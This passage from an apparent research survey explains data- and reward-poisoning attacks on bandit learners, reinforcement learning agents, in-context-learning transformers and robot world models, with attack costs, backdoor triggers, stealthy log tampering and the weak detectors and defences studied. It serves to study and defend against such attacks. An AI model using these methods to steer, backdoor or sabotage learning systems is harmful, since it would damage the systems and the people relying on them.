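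The square-root result doesn't apply to bounded rewards such as ratings and clicks. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves that when all rewards lie between 0 and 1, UCB eventually tries every option at least log(T/2) times, whatever rewards it receives. Over a million rounds, that means at least 13 tries of each option. The amount of tampering needed is then of order log T again, which is still tiny compared with the number of rounds.

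The same paper offers a defence in which the learner can check the true reward in some rounds, through a secure channel or an audit. For example, the delivery robot's operator might send somebody to time a corridor. About log T checks on average are enough to restore normal regret, no matter how much the attacker alters, and no method can do this with a number of checks that grows more slowly than log T. One of the paper's methods explores using only verified rewards, then commits to the best option and ignores all later rewards. This works because a limited number of verified rewards is enough to tell two options apart. It assumes that the true averages stay the same, so a robot that had committed to a corridor would miss a later change in traffic.

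The number of checks needed also depends on how close the options are, which nobody knows beforehand. If the operator caps checks at a vanishing share of all rounds, an attacker with unlimited means can prevent full recovery. Rangi and colleagues partly solve this for a weaker attacker, who must choose the changes before seeing what the learner picks. With B checks over T rounds, regret stays below roughly T/√B, so checking 10,000 rewards out of a million would limit the loss to the order of 10,000.

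### Changing the action instead of the reward

*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) studied an attacker who changes the learner's choice without falsifying the reward. For example, the learner picks advertisement A, the attacker makes the website show advertisement C, and the learner attributes C's poor result to A. Every click is real, so verifying the clicks wouldn't expose the attack.

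Whenever the learner picks a non-target option, this attacker substitutes the option that could plausibly be the worst, judging by the results so far. After a while, every non-target option looks about as bad as the worst one. Against UCB, the attacker needs only about log T substitutions over T rounds, provided the target is not the worst option. If it is, the attacker has nothing worse to substitute, and Liu and Lai prove that no attack of this kind can then succeed to the same degree with only a logarithmic number of substitutions.

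Their defence requires the operator to know an upper limit, A, on the number of false rounds. If there are at most A, an average over many more than A rounds can't be far wrong. The learner first tries every option repeatedly, then adds an allowance for the largest possible error to UCB's usual bonus. Its regret grows like log T or A, whichever is larger. But the guarantee no longer holds if the operator sets A too low, and if A is too high, the learner wastes rounds on options it could have ruled out.

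Defences against altered rewards often rely on a similar limit on the total size of the changes. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) tested such a defence for bandits that also take account of circumstances, such as who is visiting a website. In one simulation, an attacker with a total budget of 200 over 10,000 rounds tried to make five of ten options look worth −4. The regret of ordinary methods rose much more steeply than that of the robust method. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) addresses a harder problem in which the genuine rewards can also change in hostile ways from round to round. The attacker sees the learner's choice and its reward before altering anything, and the learner still has to know the attacker's budget.

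### Why a better learner can be easier to steer

Some bandit algorithms are designed to handle hostile rewards. The best known, Exp3, randomises its choices so that an opponent can't predict them. Its regret over T rounds grows no faster than roughly √T, whatever the rewards. Exp3 is therefore called a "no-regret" learner, because its regret per round shrinks towards zero.

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows how to steer any no-regret learner towards a target option. The attacker replaces the reward of every other option with the lowest possible value. The target's rewards stay the same unless they are also close to the minimum, in which case the attacker raises them slightly. Exp3's no-regret guarantee doesn't prevent this attack because it applies to the rewards Exp3 receives. The target is the best option according to those rewards, so the guarantee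 ensures that Exp3 will pick it.

If the learner's regret over T rounds grows like T^α and the target action's rewards stay at least a fixed amount above the minimum, the total change the attacker must make to the rewards grows no faster than T^α. A better learner has a lower α, so it takes less tampering to steer and picks the target more often. For Exp3, the changes would total something like 1,000 over a million rounds, before constant factors. In the worst case for the attacker, where the target always earns the minimum, the total grows like T^((1+α)/2), or about 32,000. Ma and Zhou's attacker needs to know α but not which algorithm the learner uses, and they prove that no attacker with so little knowledge of the algorithm can achieve a slower growth rate.

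The argument applies to bandits generally. A learner has low regret because it rarely returns to options that look inferior, and the attacker only has to lower a reward when the learner does return. Zuo cites a more precise result from 2022 by He and colleagues, that an attacker whose budget is comparable to a learner's normal regret can make the learner lose a fixed share of its reward indefinitely. A learner that can withstand a budget of C must therefore have regret of at least about order C even when nobody attacks. Liu and Lai's defence fits this pattern, since it explores more when A is larger.

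Regret is also an unreliable sign of an attack. Ma and Zhou give the example of two products that shoppers click on equally often. A seller who tricks the system into always showing one of them causes no regret, even though the other is never shown.

Zuo proposes giving up on low regret and aiming for a fixed share of the best possible reward, such as 90%. In the "smoothed response", the learner usually picks the option with the highest average but tries each of the others with a constant probability. Suppose this probability is 5% in the two-option example and the attacker has a budget of 55. The budget runs out after 50 tries of the better option, or about 1,000 rounds. After six more tries with unaltered rewards, at around round 1,120, the better option has the higher average again. Keeping the attack going for all 10,000 rounds would take a budget of about 550, and the budget needed would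 rise in proportion to T.

The drawback is that the learner spends 5% of its rounds on an option it estimates to be worse, for as long as it runs. That may be acceptable when choosing advertisements but not medical treatments. Zuo's second method, the "quantal response", tries less promising options less often. With two options and the same 90% goal, it tries an option that looks worthless about once in 400 rounds. It therefore wastes fewer rounds, but would take longer to recover from an attack that had made the best option look worthless.

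### Fake clicks and ratings

Most of these attacks require the attacker to intercept each reward after seeing the learner's choice. Jun and colleagues had large web systems in mind, where separate programs record the choice, collect the reward and update the learner. An insider, or a hacker who broke into the connections between those programs, might be able to alter rewards on the way, but an ordinary user can't.

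*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real restaurant customers, though people can open fake accounts and add ratings within the permitted range. This is more limited than altering rewards, because the genuine ratings remain. But a fake user can rate any restaurant at any time, whereas an attacker who intercepts rewards can alter only the reward for the option the learner has just picked.

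Suppose a rival restaurant averages 0.8 over 100 genuine ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attacker wants to bring it down to 0.5, safely below the target. Sixty ratings of 0 are enough, since 80/160 = 0.5. The attack works better once the rival has plenty of ratings, because UCB's bonus for uncertainty is then small. After the fake ratings arrive, UCB stops recommending the rival, so its average stays low, like the robot's estimate for the corridor it avoided. The number of fake ratings needed again grows only like log T. If a sudden batch would look suspicious, the attacker can spread the ratings over time.

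Zeng and colleagues tested this on ten films with averages taken from real ratings, and chose the least popular film as the target. Over a million rounds, UCB picked it 99.68% of the time. Nearly all of the remaining 0.32% came from the attacker waiting until each of the nine other films had 346 ratings, or about 3,100 in total. When the same fake ratings arrived at random times, UCB picked the target only 0.02% of the time, presumably because the popular films had by then collected far more genuine ratings. An attacker therefore needs good timing as well as fake accounts, and many review sites make that easier by showing how many ratings each item has.

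The result assumes that the learner doesn't filter or audit its ratings, and that it gets genuine ratings only for what it recommends. Both assumptions favour the attacker. People also rate restaurants they found themselves, and Zeng and colleagues note that if such ratings keep arriving at a steady rate, they dilute the fakes, and the attacker's cost may grow in proportion to T.

The attack also takes much more tampering when the target is about as bad as the scale allows. In the example with true averages of 1 and 0, if the lowest permitted reward is 0, the attacker can't lower the better option to −0.1. Lowering it to 0 only makes the two options look equal, so the attacker has to promote the target as well. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) calculates the mixture that requires the fewest fake ratings when the attacker plants them before launch. This is training-time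 poisoning, though the victim keeps learning in use. Against UCB, the number of fake ratings grows roughly as T^(2/3), and two thirds of them must praise the target. This much praise is needed because the learner keeps picking the target, and each honest bad rating dilutes the fake ones.

For ten options, a million rounds and σ = 0.5, their formula gives about 124,000 fake ratings, about 82,000 of which praise the target. That is roughly one rating in eight, far more than the logarithmic results would suggest and easier for a site to notice. The calculation assumes that the learner starts with only a handful of genuine ratings for each option. An established site has many more, which makes its averages harder to shift. But UCB's uncertainty estimate for an option also shrinks as ratings accumulate, so a rival that falls behind gets fewer chances to recover. Zeng and colleagues leave open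 which effect is stronger.

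## What changes when the learner's actions affect what it meets next?

A robot that turns left ends up in a different place with different options, whereas a bandit's actions don't affect what it meets next. This dependence on earlier actions helps an attacker, because a false reward in one place also changes how the robot values every place that leads there. But the attacker can teach the robot what to do in a given place only when the robot is there, which may be rare.

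### A corridor with five states

Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a reward for each action, and "dynamics", the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward k steps away count γᵏ times as much as an immediate one.

The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and the best actions from then on. An agent that uses Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After taking action a in state s, it updates one entry:

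Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward, α is the step size, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent bases its estimate for each state partly on its estimate for the next, so an error about one state spreads back to the states before it.

In their work on reward poisoning, Zhang and colleagues use a corridor with a wall at the left end and a goal at the right. Every move costs 0.1, reaching the goal pays 1, and the agent then starts again from state 4, next to the goal. With γ = 0.9, the true Q-values are:

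| Action | State 1 (by the wall) | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.385 | 0.539 | 0.710 | 0.900 |
| Left | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.385 | 0.539 |

The best policy is to go right in every state. The attacker wants the agent to go left in state 1, where it bumps into the wall and stays put, and right in the other states. In state 1, the value of going left is only about 0.14 lower than that of going right, because a single bump loses little reward if the agent then heads for the goal.

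### How big does the lie have to be?

Zhang and colleagues let the attacker add a number δ to each reward, up to a limit of Δ in either direction. If the attacker lowers every reward by Δ, the total discounted reward falls by

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ),

which is 10Δ when γ = 0.9. The attacker can do no more than that to any Q-value. At worst, the best action looks 10Δ worse than it is and the target action looks 10Δ better, so the target can't overtake the best action if the gap g is more than 20Δ. In general, the attack must fail if

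Δ < (1 − γ)g/2.

To find a limit above which the attack can succeed, Zhang and colleagues start from the Q-table the attacker would like the agent to have. In the states the attacker cares about, they raise the value of the target action by Δ/(1 + γ) and lower the values of the others by the same amount. The target action then comes out on top if 2Δ/(1 + γ) exceeds the gap, which means

Δ > (1 + γ)g/2.

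The attacker can produce this table without changing any reward by more than the limit, Δ. To give an action its Q-value in the table, the attacker sets the reward to that Q-value minus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. The attack moves neither Q-value by more than Δ/(1 + γ), so the reward changes by at most (1 + γ) · Δ/(1 + γ) = Δ.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the gap is 0.4 in the only state that matters to the attacker. The agent is safe from the target policy in the long run below 0.02, the attack is feasible above 0.38, and the two results don't settle the values in between. For the corridor, which has a smaller gap, the thresholds are 0.0069 and 0.132. The undecided range is wider for a more far-sighted agent. With γ = 0.99 and a gap of 0.4, it runs from 0.002 to 0.398.

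Changing rewards by the upper threshold is enough for an attack to succeed, but smaller changes can also work. In the corridor, where the threshold is 0.132, an attacker could raise the reward for hitting the wall by 0.104 and lower the reward for every step to the right by the same amount. Hitting the wall forever would then be worth 0.04, and leaving it only 0.027.

These results assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its step size shrinks at a suitable rate. They also suggest defending the agent by designing rewards so that the best action beats the others by a wide margin. Multiplying all rewards by ten widens the margins but won't help if the amount by which the attacker can change a reward grows in proportion, as it would for someone who can turn any thumbs-up into a thumbs-down.

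### Leading the agent to where it must be taught

A feasible attack can still be too slow to be useful. Zhang and colleagues measure how slow an attack is by counting the steps on which the agent's Q-table doesn't yet produce the target policy, rather than by adding up the changes to the rewards.

A non-adaptive attack changes each reward based on what the agent just did and where it ended up, not on what it has learned so far. In the corridor, such an attacker has to wait for the agent to reach the wall by chance. The agent prefers to go right and takes a random action on one step in ten, so it goes left on one step in twenty. It therefore needs about 8,000 steps on average to get from state 4 to state 1. Each extra state multiplies the wait by roughly 19, so a corridor with one more state would take about 153,000 steps. This is why the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number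 of states.

An adaptive attacker uses the agent's current Q-table to lead the agent to the wall. Whenever the agent steps left, the attacker adds just enough reward to make left the preferred action in that state. Whenever the agent steps right, the attacker subtracts enough reward to make right look worse. The agent soon reaches state 1, where the attacker teaches it to hit the wall. The attacker then restores the preference for going right in the other states.

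The method begins with the target state farthest from the start and works back, so that the agent can reach each remaining target state without passing through one where the attacker has already taught it what to do. If the attacker first taught the agent to go right in state 2, the agent would hardly ever reach state 1 again.

In 1,000 simulated runs with a limit of 0.2, the non-adaptive attack needed 9,430 steps on average, close to the time the agent takes to wander to the wall. The adaptive attack needed 30 with a limit of 1, and a version that Zhang and colleagues refined with reinforcement learning needed 13. The larger limit explains part of this advantage, but adaptive attacks were still faster when both kinds had a limit of 2. In corridors of 3 to 12 states, the time needed grew exponentially with length for the best non-adaptive attack and linearly for the adaptive ones.

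The attack is guaranteed to be fast only under two conditions. First, the attacker must be free to make changes large enough to override the agent's current preferences. When changes in the corridor were limited to 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones. Second, there must be few target states. The bound on the number of steps contains the factor (A/ε)ᵏ, where A is the number of actions, ε is the rate of random exploration and k is the number of target states. With two actions and ε = 0.1, this factor is 20 for one target state and 160,000 for four. The bound is polynomial only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. It may be much too high, given how quickly the attack worked in practice.

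The adaptive attacker needs to know the environment and read the agent's Q-table, which an outsider normally can't do. Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack on a neural network that had already learned to balance a pole on a cart and was still training. It ruined the network's performance much faster than an attack that subtracted 1.1 from every reward. They froze all but the last layer of the network to keep the attacker's problem manageable, so the test was much simpler than attacking a full-sized robot controller.

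### When the attacker wants to stop paying

Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful even if the attacker has to keep changing rewards forever. The attacker who adds 0.104 to the reward each time the agent hits the wall must keep doing so, because the agent now hits it repeatedly.

The attacker can instead leave the rewards for target actions alone. Each hit on the wall then gives a reward of −0.1, which adds up to −1 over a discounted lifetime. The true value of leaving the wall is 0.385, so the attacker must lower the reward for leaving by more than 1.385. This change is much larger, but the attacker has to make it only when the agent tries to leave. The most efficient attacks on bandits make the same trade-off.

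In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked out when such an attack is possible in a linear Markov decision process, where each state-action pair has a list of d features, φ(s, a). The reward at step h of an episode is the product φ(s, a)·θₕ, where θₕ is a list of weights, and the dynamics are linear in the same features. The process counts as attackable if an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow the target policy in nearly all episodes while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

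To decide this, they look for false reward weights θ†ₕ that give the target policy the largest possible lead, ε. Writing π†(s) for the target action in state s and Q† for the Q-values under the false rewards, the search has three constraints:

1. Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ ε + Q†(s, a) for every other action a. The target action beats each alternative by at least ε.
2. φ(s, π†(s))·θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s))·θₕ. Target actions keep their true rewards, so the attacker pays nothing while the agent obeys.
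3. ‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d. The false rewards stay within the normal range.

The first two apply in every state that the target policy visits. This is a convex program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. The process is attackable exactly when the largest possible ε is above zero.

A one-step example shows how a process can resist an attack. Suppose there is a single feature, with a value of 0.5 for the target action and 1 for the alternative, and that the true weight is 0.8. The true rewards are then 0.4 and 0.8. The second constraint fixes the false weight at 0.8 too, so the alternative stays 0.4 ahead and the attack fails. Each time the agent takes the target action, it receives the true reward of 0.4, from which it learns that the weight is 0.8 and the alternative must be worth 0.8. The attacker's occasional false rewards for the alternative can't outweigh this evidence.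 If each action had its own feature, the agent would learn nothing about the alternative from taking the target action, and the attacker could lower the alternative's reward freely.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a process that fails the test "intrinsically robust", which slightly overstates what they prove. Their proof shows that one standard algorithm can't be steered with little interference, but it leaves open whether some other no-regret learner could be. They also note that an attacker who accepts a policy close to the target may succeed where the exact target is out of reach.

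Real control problems are rarely linear, so the researchers trained software to find features that make three simulated tasks approximately linear. They ran the program on the result, then attacked a learning agent for up to 20,000 episodes in 100 environments for each predicted outcome. The table shows how often the agent's final behaviour matched the prediction.

| Task | Attacker's target | Attack succeeded where predicted | Attack failed where predicted |
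|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (two-legged runner) | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | Climb the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the pendulum sideways | 97% | 93% |

The test's predictions are good, but 7% to 12% of its "robust" verdicts were wrong. A bigger problem is that the verdict applies to the learned features rather than to the task. Because the software finds different features each time it trains, the test can rate the same pendulum vulnerable in one run and robust in the next. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that the test may guarantee nothing about the original, non-linear environment. A deep network also changes its features as it learns, so a verdict can become outdated. For now, the test is better for explaining why some agents resist attack than for certifying any particular robot.

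They also describe an attacker who doesn't know the environment and has to estimate it while the agent learns. If a long list of conditions holds, the total change to the rewards grows roughly like T^(3/4) over T episodes, or about 32,000 for a million episodes, ignoring constant factors.

### Changing where actions lead

So far the attacker has falsified rewards. In a physical setting it may be easier to interfere with the dynamics, for instance by wetting a floor so that a robot slips, or by buying up stock so that a warehouse's orders arrive late. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) analyses attackers who can change rewards, dynamics or both.

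An attacker who changes the dynamics makes an unwanted action less attractive by making it more likely to end in a bad state. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the attacker shifts 10% of the probability from a state worth 1 to a state worth 0, the action loses 0.09 in value. To cancel a lead of 0.4, the attacker would have to shift about 44%. If the best and worst states differ in value by only 0.3, even a complete shift removes just 0.27, so changing that action's dynamics can't cancel the lead. Changing rewards has no such limit unless somebody imposes one. Finding the smallest sufficient change is also harder for dynamics than for rewards, because the problem is no longer convex. Rakhsha and colleagues' combined attack changes the dynamics where that requires a smaller change, and makes up the rest with rewards.

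If the agent learns while in use, the attacker intervenes only when the agent departs from the target policy. As with bandits, a good learner departs less and less often, so the average change the attacker makes per step shrinks towards zero. The attacker needs to know the true rewards and dynamics but not which algorithm the agent uses.

*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the environment's dynamics. The attacker sits between the environment and the agent and edits the records from which the agent learns. With some probability, it replaces the recorded next state with one drawn at random, with equal chances, from all the states the action could have led to. If a robot's step forward succeeds 90% of the time and slips 10% of the time, editing half of the records this way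 makes the step appear to succeed only 70% of the time. Each edited record still describes something that could have happened, so none looks wrong on its own. Li and colleagues tested the method only in a maze. On a real robot, the edited record would also have to match what the cameras show a moment later.

An attacker can also falsify what the agent observes while it learns. In an experiment described in the survey *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), Kos and Song altered the images reaching an agent that was still training but already played the video game Pong as well as it could. Calculated changes did much more harm than random noise, and calculating a new one for every tenth frame worked almost as well as doing so for every frame. According to *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), an attacker without the agent's weights can train a substitute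 network alongside the agent's and use it to design the false observations.

Small amounts of tampering have had mixed effects. In another experiment in the 2018 survey, attackers altered at most 5% of the agent's experiences at each training step. The agent learned more slowly but still found the best actions in the end. A more selective attack need not cause general damage. In *Execute Order 66* (2022), an attacker who could read the agent's weights slightly changed a small share of its observations so that it would misbehave in one chosen situation, which it had never encountered in training, or whenever a certain watermark appeared.

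### Poisoned rewards without any change to the weights

Some agents learn new tasks without updating their weights. A transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, can use a record of its recent actions and rewards to choose each new action. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. The record is part of the learner state, so inserting false rewards into it is an online attack even though the weights are frozen.

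*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026; first released in 2025) studied the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a model trained on many different tasks to predict the best action from a record of past steps. The researchers tested it on bandit problems with five options and 500 rounds. An attacker could falsify the reward in 40% of rounds, with a penalty for exceeding a set size of change. The table shows the regret, measured by the true rewards. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

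| Learner | No attack | Attack designed for that learner |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 |
| UCB that discards extreme rewards | 15.8 | 82.5 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| DPT after adversarial training | 13.0 | 24.2 |

For the last row, Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the model and a population of attackers against each other. The attackers learned to lower the model's true reward, and the model learned to find the best action from poisoned records. The researchers suggest the model does well because it has learned what normal tasks look like and can give less weight to reward patterns that no normal task would produce.

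The defence depends heavily on the kind of attacker used in training. The attackers in the table add a fixed amount to each option's rewards. When Sasnauskas and colleagues used an attacker that reads the history and adapts to it, the same defended model's regret rose to 88, about as high as with no defence. Training against adaptive attackers lowered this to 37 but raised regret without any attack from about 14 to 21. The figures for adaptive attacks vary a lot between runs, but not enough to explain the drop from 88 to 37.

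They also tested the model in a small simulated room with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other. Ordinary DPT scored 307 without an attack and 144 under one, while the defended DPT scored 267 and 242. Natural policy gradient, a conventional method with no special defence, scored 242 and 229, so it did nearly as well under attack as the defended DPT. But it needed 100 episodes of practice in each new room, while DPT needed only a few steps to work out where to go.

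The defense is hard to use in practice mainly because the defended model has to learn from correct answers. The researchers know the best option for a simulated bandit, but nobody has a list of the best actions for a household robot. When the researchers replaced 30% of the correct answers with the second-best option, regret under attack rose from 24 to 41. However, an operator can remove the poisoned experience by clearing the record.

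### What the other defences guarantee

Adversarial training is supported by experiments but not by proof. Other researchers have designed learners with proven guarantees, but each guarantee depends on an assumption about the attacker.

Researchers often assume that the total corruption, C, is limited. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) gave the first guarantee under this assumption for agents that act over several steps while an attacker corrupts both rewards and dynamics. It combines the usual optimism about untried actions with a cautious procedure for eliminating bad ones. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, then showed that corruption need only add to the agent's normal regret instead of multiplying it. Over a million episodes, normal regret might be around 1,000, so a corruption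 of 500 would bring it to the order of 1,500 rather than 500,000. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, achieved the best possible worst-case growth rate with a learner that doesn't need to know C in advance, which is useful because an attacker wouldn't disclose it.

No learner can improve much on these guarantees. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves that for some problems every algorithm must lose at least (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64, where H is the number of steps in an episode and d measures the problem's complexity. With H = 10 and d = 11, that is 1.25C, even for an agent that knows C. The guarantees are therefore useful against an attacker with brief access, such as someone who gets into a warehouse for one shift. If an attacker keeps corrupting 1% of episodes, however,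 C grows in proportion to T, and the loss per episode does not approach zero.

In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) assume that the attacker makes the smallest change that puts the target policy ahead by a certain margin, with no fixed limit on the size of that change. Such an attack leaves a trace, because the attacker lowers each better alternative until it trails the target by exactly that margin. If the margin is 0.1 and the alternatives trail by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the first two are suspect and the third is probably unaltered. The defended agent considers all the true rewards that could have led to what it sees, and picks the policy that does best in the worst case.

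The defended agent is then guaranteed to perform at least as well under the true rewards as it appears to under the false ones. In an example with four states, the attacker's target policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defended agent scored 0.03, and the best policy scored 0.34. The guarantee applies to an agent that plans from a complete set of poisoned rewards, rather than one that learns step by step. It also depends on the attacker changing the rewards as little as possible. An attacker can remove the ties that reveal the attack by lowering each alternative slightly more than necessary, in varying amounts.

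An attacker can go further and make the deception random. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) gives a military example. One side sends drones to find out whether the other has unlimited air defences. Whether or not its defences are unlimited, the defender tosses a coin to decide whether to use them while the drones are probing. The drones' reports then contain no information about whether the defences are unlimited, even if the side that sent the drones knows about the coin toss. If each possibility calls for a different plan and the wrong plan leads to a loss of at least 10, the expected loss is at least 5 with any learning method.

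The proof is sound, but "invincible" holds only under the paper's conditions. In this training-time poisoning attack, the attacker chooses the deception before training starts and keeps it up until training ends, after which the agent acts without learning any more. If the agent kept learning in use, the first real attack would reveal whether the air defences were there, and the attacker would have to keep falsifying what the agent saw.

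## What happens when a robot is fine-tuned on data it has recorded?

A robot arm can't practise by failing a million times, as an agent in a simulator can. Developers therefore usually start with a vision-language-action model already trained on a large collection of recordings, and fine-tune it on new recordings of the job at hand. Some of the new recordings can come from robots already at work, so an attacker who alters those recordings can change what the robots do next.

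### How a robot learns on the job

The simplest way to fine-tune a robot on recorded data is imitation. A person guides the robot's arm through a task by remote control, and the model learns to make the same movements in the same situations. Once the robot works by itself, it can log its own attempts step by step. A person who sees it about to fail can also take over and record a correction. With reinforcement learning, the model can learn from failures too. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from deployment as parts of one stage, "post-training".

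*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the company Physical Intelligence does this. Its robots attempt a task, people label each attempt a success or a failure, and expert operators watch some attempts and step in when needed. A second network then learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 100 steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot has made twenty steps' worth of progress in ten, so the software marks the action as positive. If the second prediction is 95, the robot has made only five steps' worth of progress, and the mark is negative. The robot's model trains on all the recordings with these marks attached. When the robot is working, the software always gives the model the positive mark, which prompts the kind of movement that went with progress.

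The team has no fixed schedule for updates. It collects a batch of recordings, retrains the robots and sends them back to work. A single round often brought a clear improvement. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

The people who check this data look for clumsy robots rather than sabotage. The method marks every human correction as positive, whatever the second network predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but somebody with an operator's access could use the rule to teach the robot bad movements directly. To avoid drift, each round fine-tunes the original pre-trained model instead of the latest version. But each round uses everything recorded for the task so far, so a false recording affects every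 later round until somebody deletes it.

Other systems update much faster. *SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, describes ten robots that send their recordings to a shared model in the cloud. New weights typically reach the robots within seconds to tens of seconds, and each robot switches to them between attempts. At that speed, nobody can review a recording before it takes effect. Such learning is still commercially attractive. In one comparison, three hours of it raised the success rate from 57% to 80%, while 80 more hours of ordinary demonstrations raised it only from 58% to 61%. New recordings make up between 20% and 80% of the training examples for each task. Their share rises when the model fits them badly, which might happen if some were false.

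In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 two-armed robots to improve one shared model, which reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the idea to as many as 96 robots, without additional expert corrections. When robots share a model, a false recording from one can affect all the others.

*BEE* (2026) keeps the model close to human corrections only where people correct it consistently, which should reduce the effect of occasional false corrections but not of frequent ones. *VLRLA* (2026) applies in-context reinforcement learning to robots, which leaves their weights fixed, so an attacker would have to falsify a robot's history of actions and rewards instead.

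### How a wrong prediction becomes a bad plan

Some robots plan before they act, using a world model, a network that predicts what an action will lead to. Given a state s and an action a, it predicts the next state, P(s, a). Training reduces the squared distance between this prediction and the next state s′ in the robot's records:

loss = Σ ‖s′ − P(s, a)‖²

To choose an action, the planner uses the model to simulate many sequences of actions and estimates the reward for each. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence before planning again, as is usual in model predictive control.

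Suppose a robot has to push a box to a mark 10 cm away, and the table ends 1 cm beyond the mark. A hard push moves the box 12 cm and a gentle one 9 cm, so a planner with an accurate model picks the gentle push. If fine-tuning on false records makes the model predict that a hard push moves the box only 10 cm, this 2 cm error leads the planner to pick the hard push, and the box falls off the table. Planning again after every step corrects many such errors, but it can't undo the fall.

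If hard pushes make up a tenth of the robot's records, an attacker can falsify every hard push by altering only 10% of the data.

### Poisoning a world model

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes SWAAP, an attack on a world model that a developer trains on a large general data set and then periodically updates with records from a deployed robot. The paper calls SWAAP a training-time attack, but it is an online attack if the robot is already in use. The attacker might break into the logging software or the service that collects the logs, or might be an insider with permission to edit them.

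In the main tests, the world model had learned from a million clean transitions, each recording the starting state, action, reward and next state for one step. Its next update used 5,000 more. The attacker could change only the next state, in at most 500 (10%) of the new transitions.

The attacker first searches for a harmful world model, one that leads to bad plans even though its predictions stay close to the truth. The attacker can't install this model directly, so they falsify records that the victim will use for ordinary fine-tuning. They pick the recorded transitions that disagree most with the harmful model and adjust them until the training gradient moves the victim's model towards the harmful one. A second term in the attacker's objective keeps each change about as large as the victim model's normal prediction error. If that model is usually wrong by 2 cm, a record that is false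 by 2 cm attracts little attention.

All this requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's design, its weights before the update and its training loss, and can run a clean copy of the environment. Hu and colleagues present this as a worst case, and as relevant to models whose weights are public. In the main tests, the attacker also edits the model's compressed internal description of each state, not the camera image. If a robot stores only images, the attacker would have to find an image that produces the desired description.

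The main system attacked was TD-MPC2, which compares 512 predicted sequences of three steps each. The table shows its average scores on five of the 12 simulated tasks.

| Task | No attack | Random changes | SWAAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 826 | 775 |
| Dog running | 637 | 607 | 478 |
| Cheetah running | 838 | 830 | 806 |
| Hand twirling a pen | 3,574 | 3,024 | 2,771 |
| Arm pushing an object | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 |

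Across the 12 tasks, SWAAP lowered the score by 4% to 25%, with an average of about 13%. On two tasks, random changes did more harm than SWAAP's calculated ones.

Hu and colleagues chose these settings to make the attack hard to notice. With less weight on concealment, the walking humanoid's score fell to 521. The score fell to 242 when the attacker altered 30% of the records, but only to 844 with 1%. Even when extra clean data meant that the same 500 false records were among 25,000 instead of 5,000, the score was only 679, although results varied a lot between episodes.

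The defences in the study did badly. One detector adds up prediction errors over time and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. On the humanoid task, it flagged poisoned and clean data about equally often, roughly 10% of the time. It did better against a less careful attack on the pushing task, flagging 40% of the poisoned data and 6% of the clean data. Another defence, TRIM, discards the records that the model predicts worst. It lowered the humanoid's score from 521 to 183, perhaps because it threw out clean records and kept the false ones. Neither defence was designed for this attack, and Hu and colleagues don't rule out that stronger ones would work.

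The basic attack creates mismatches between a recorded next state and the starting state in the following record, which a simple check can detect. A weaker version keeps the records consistent, but it still cut the humanoid's score to 784 with 5% of the records altered.

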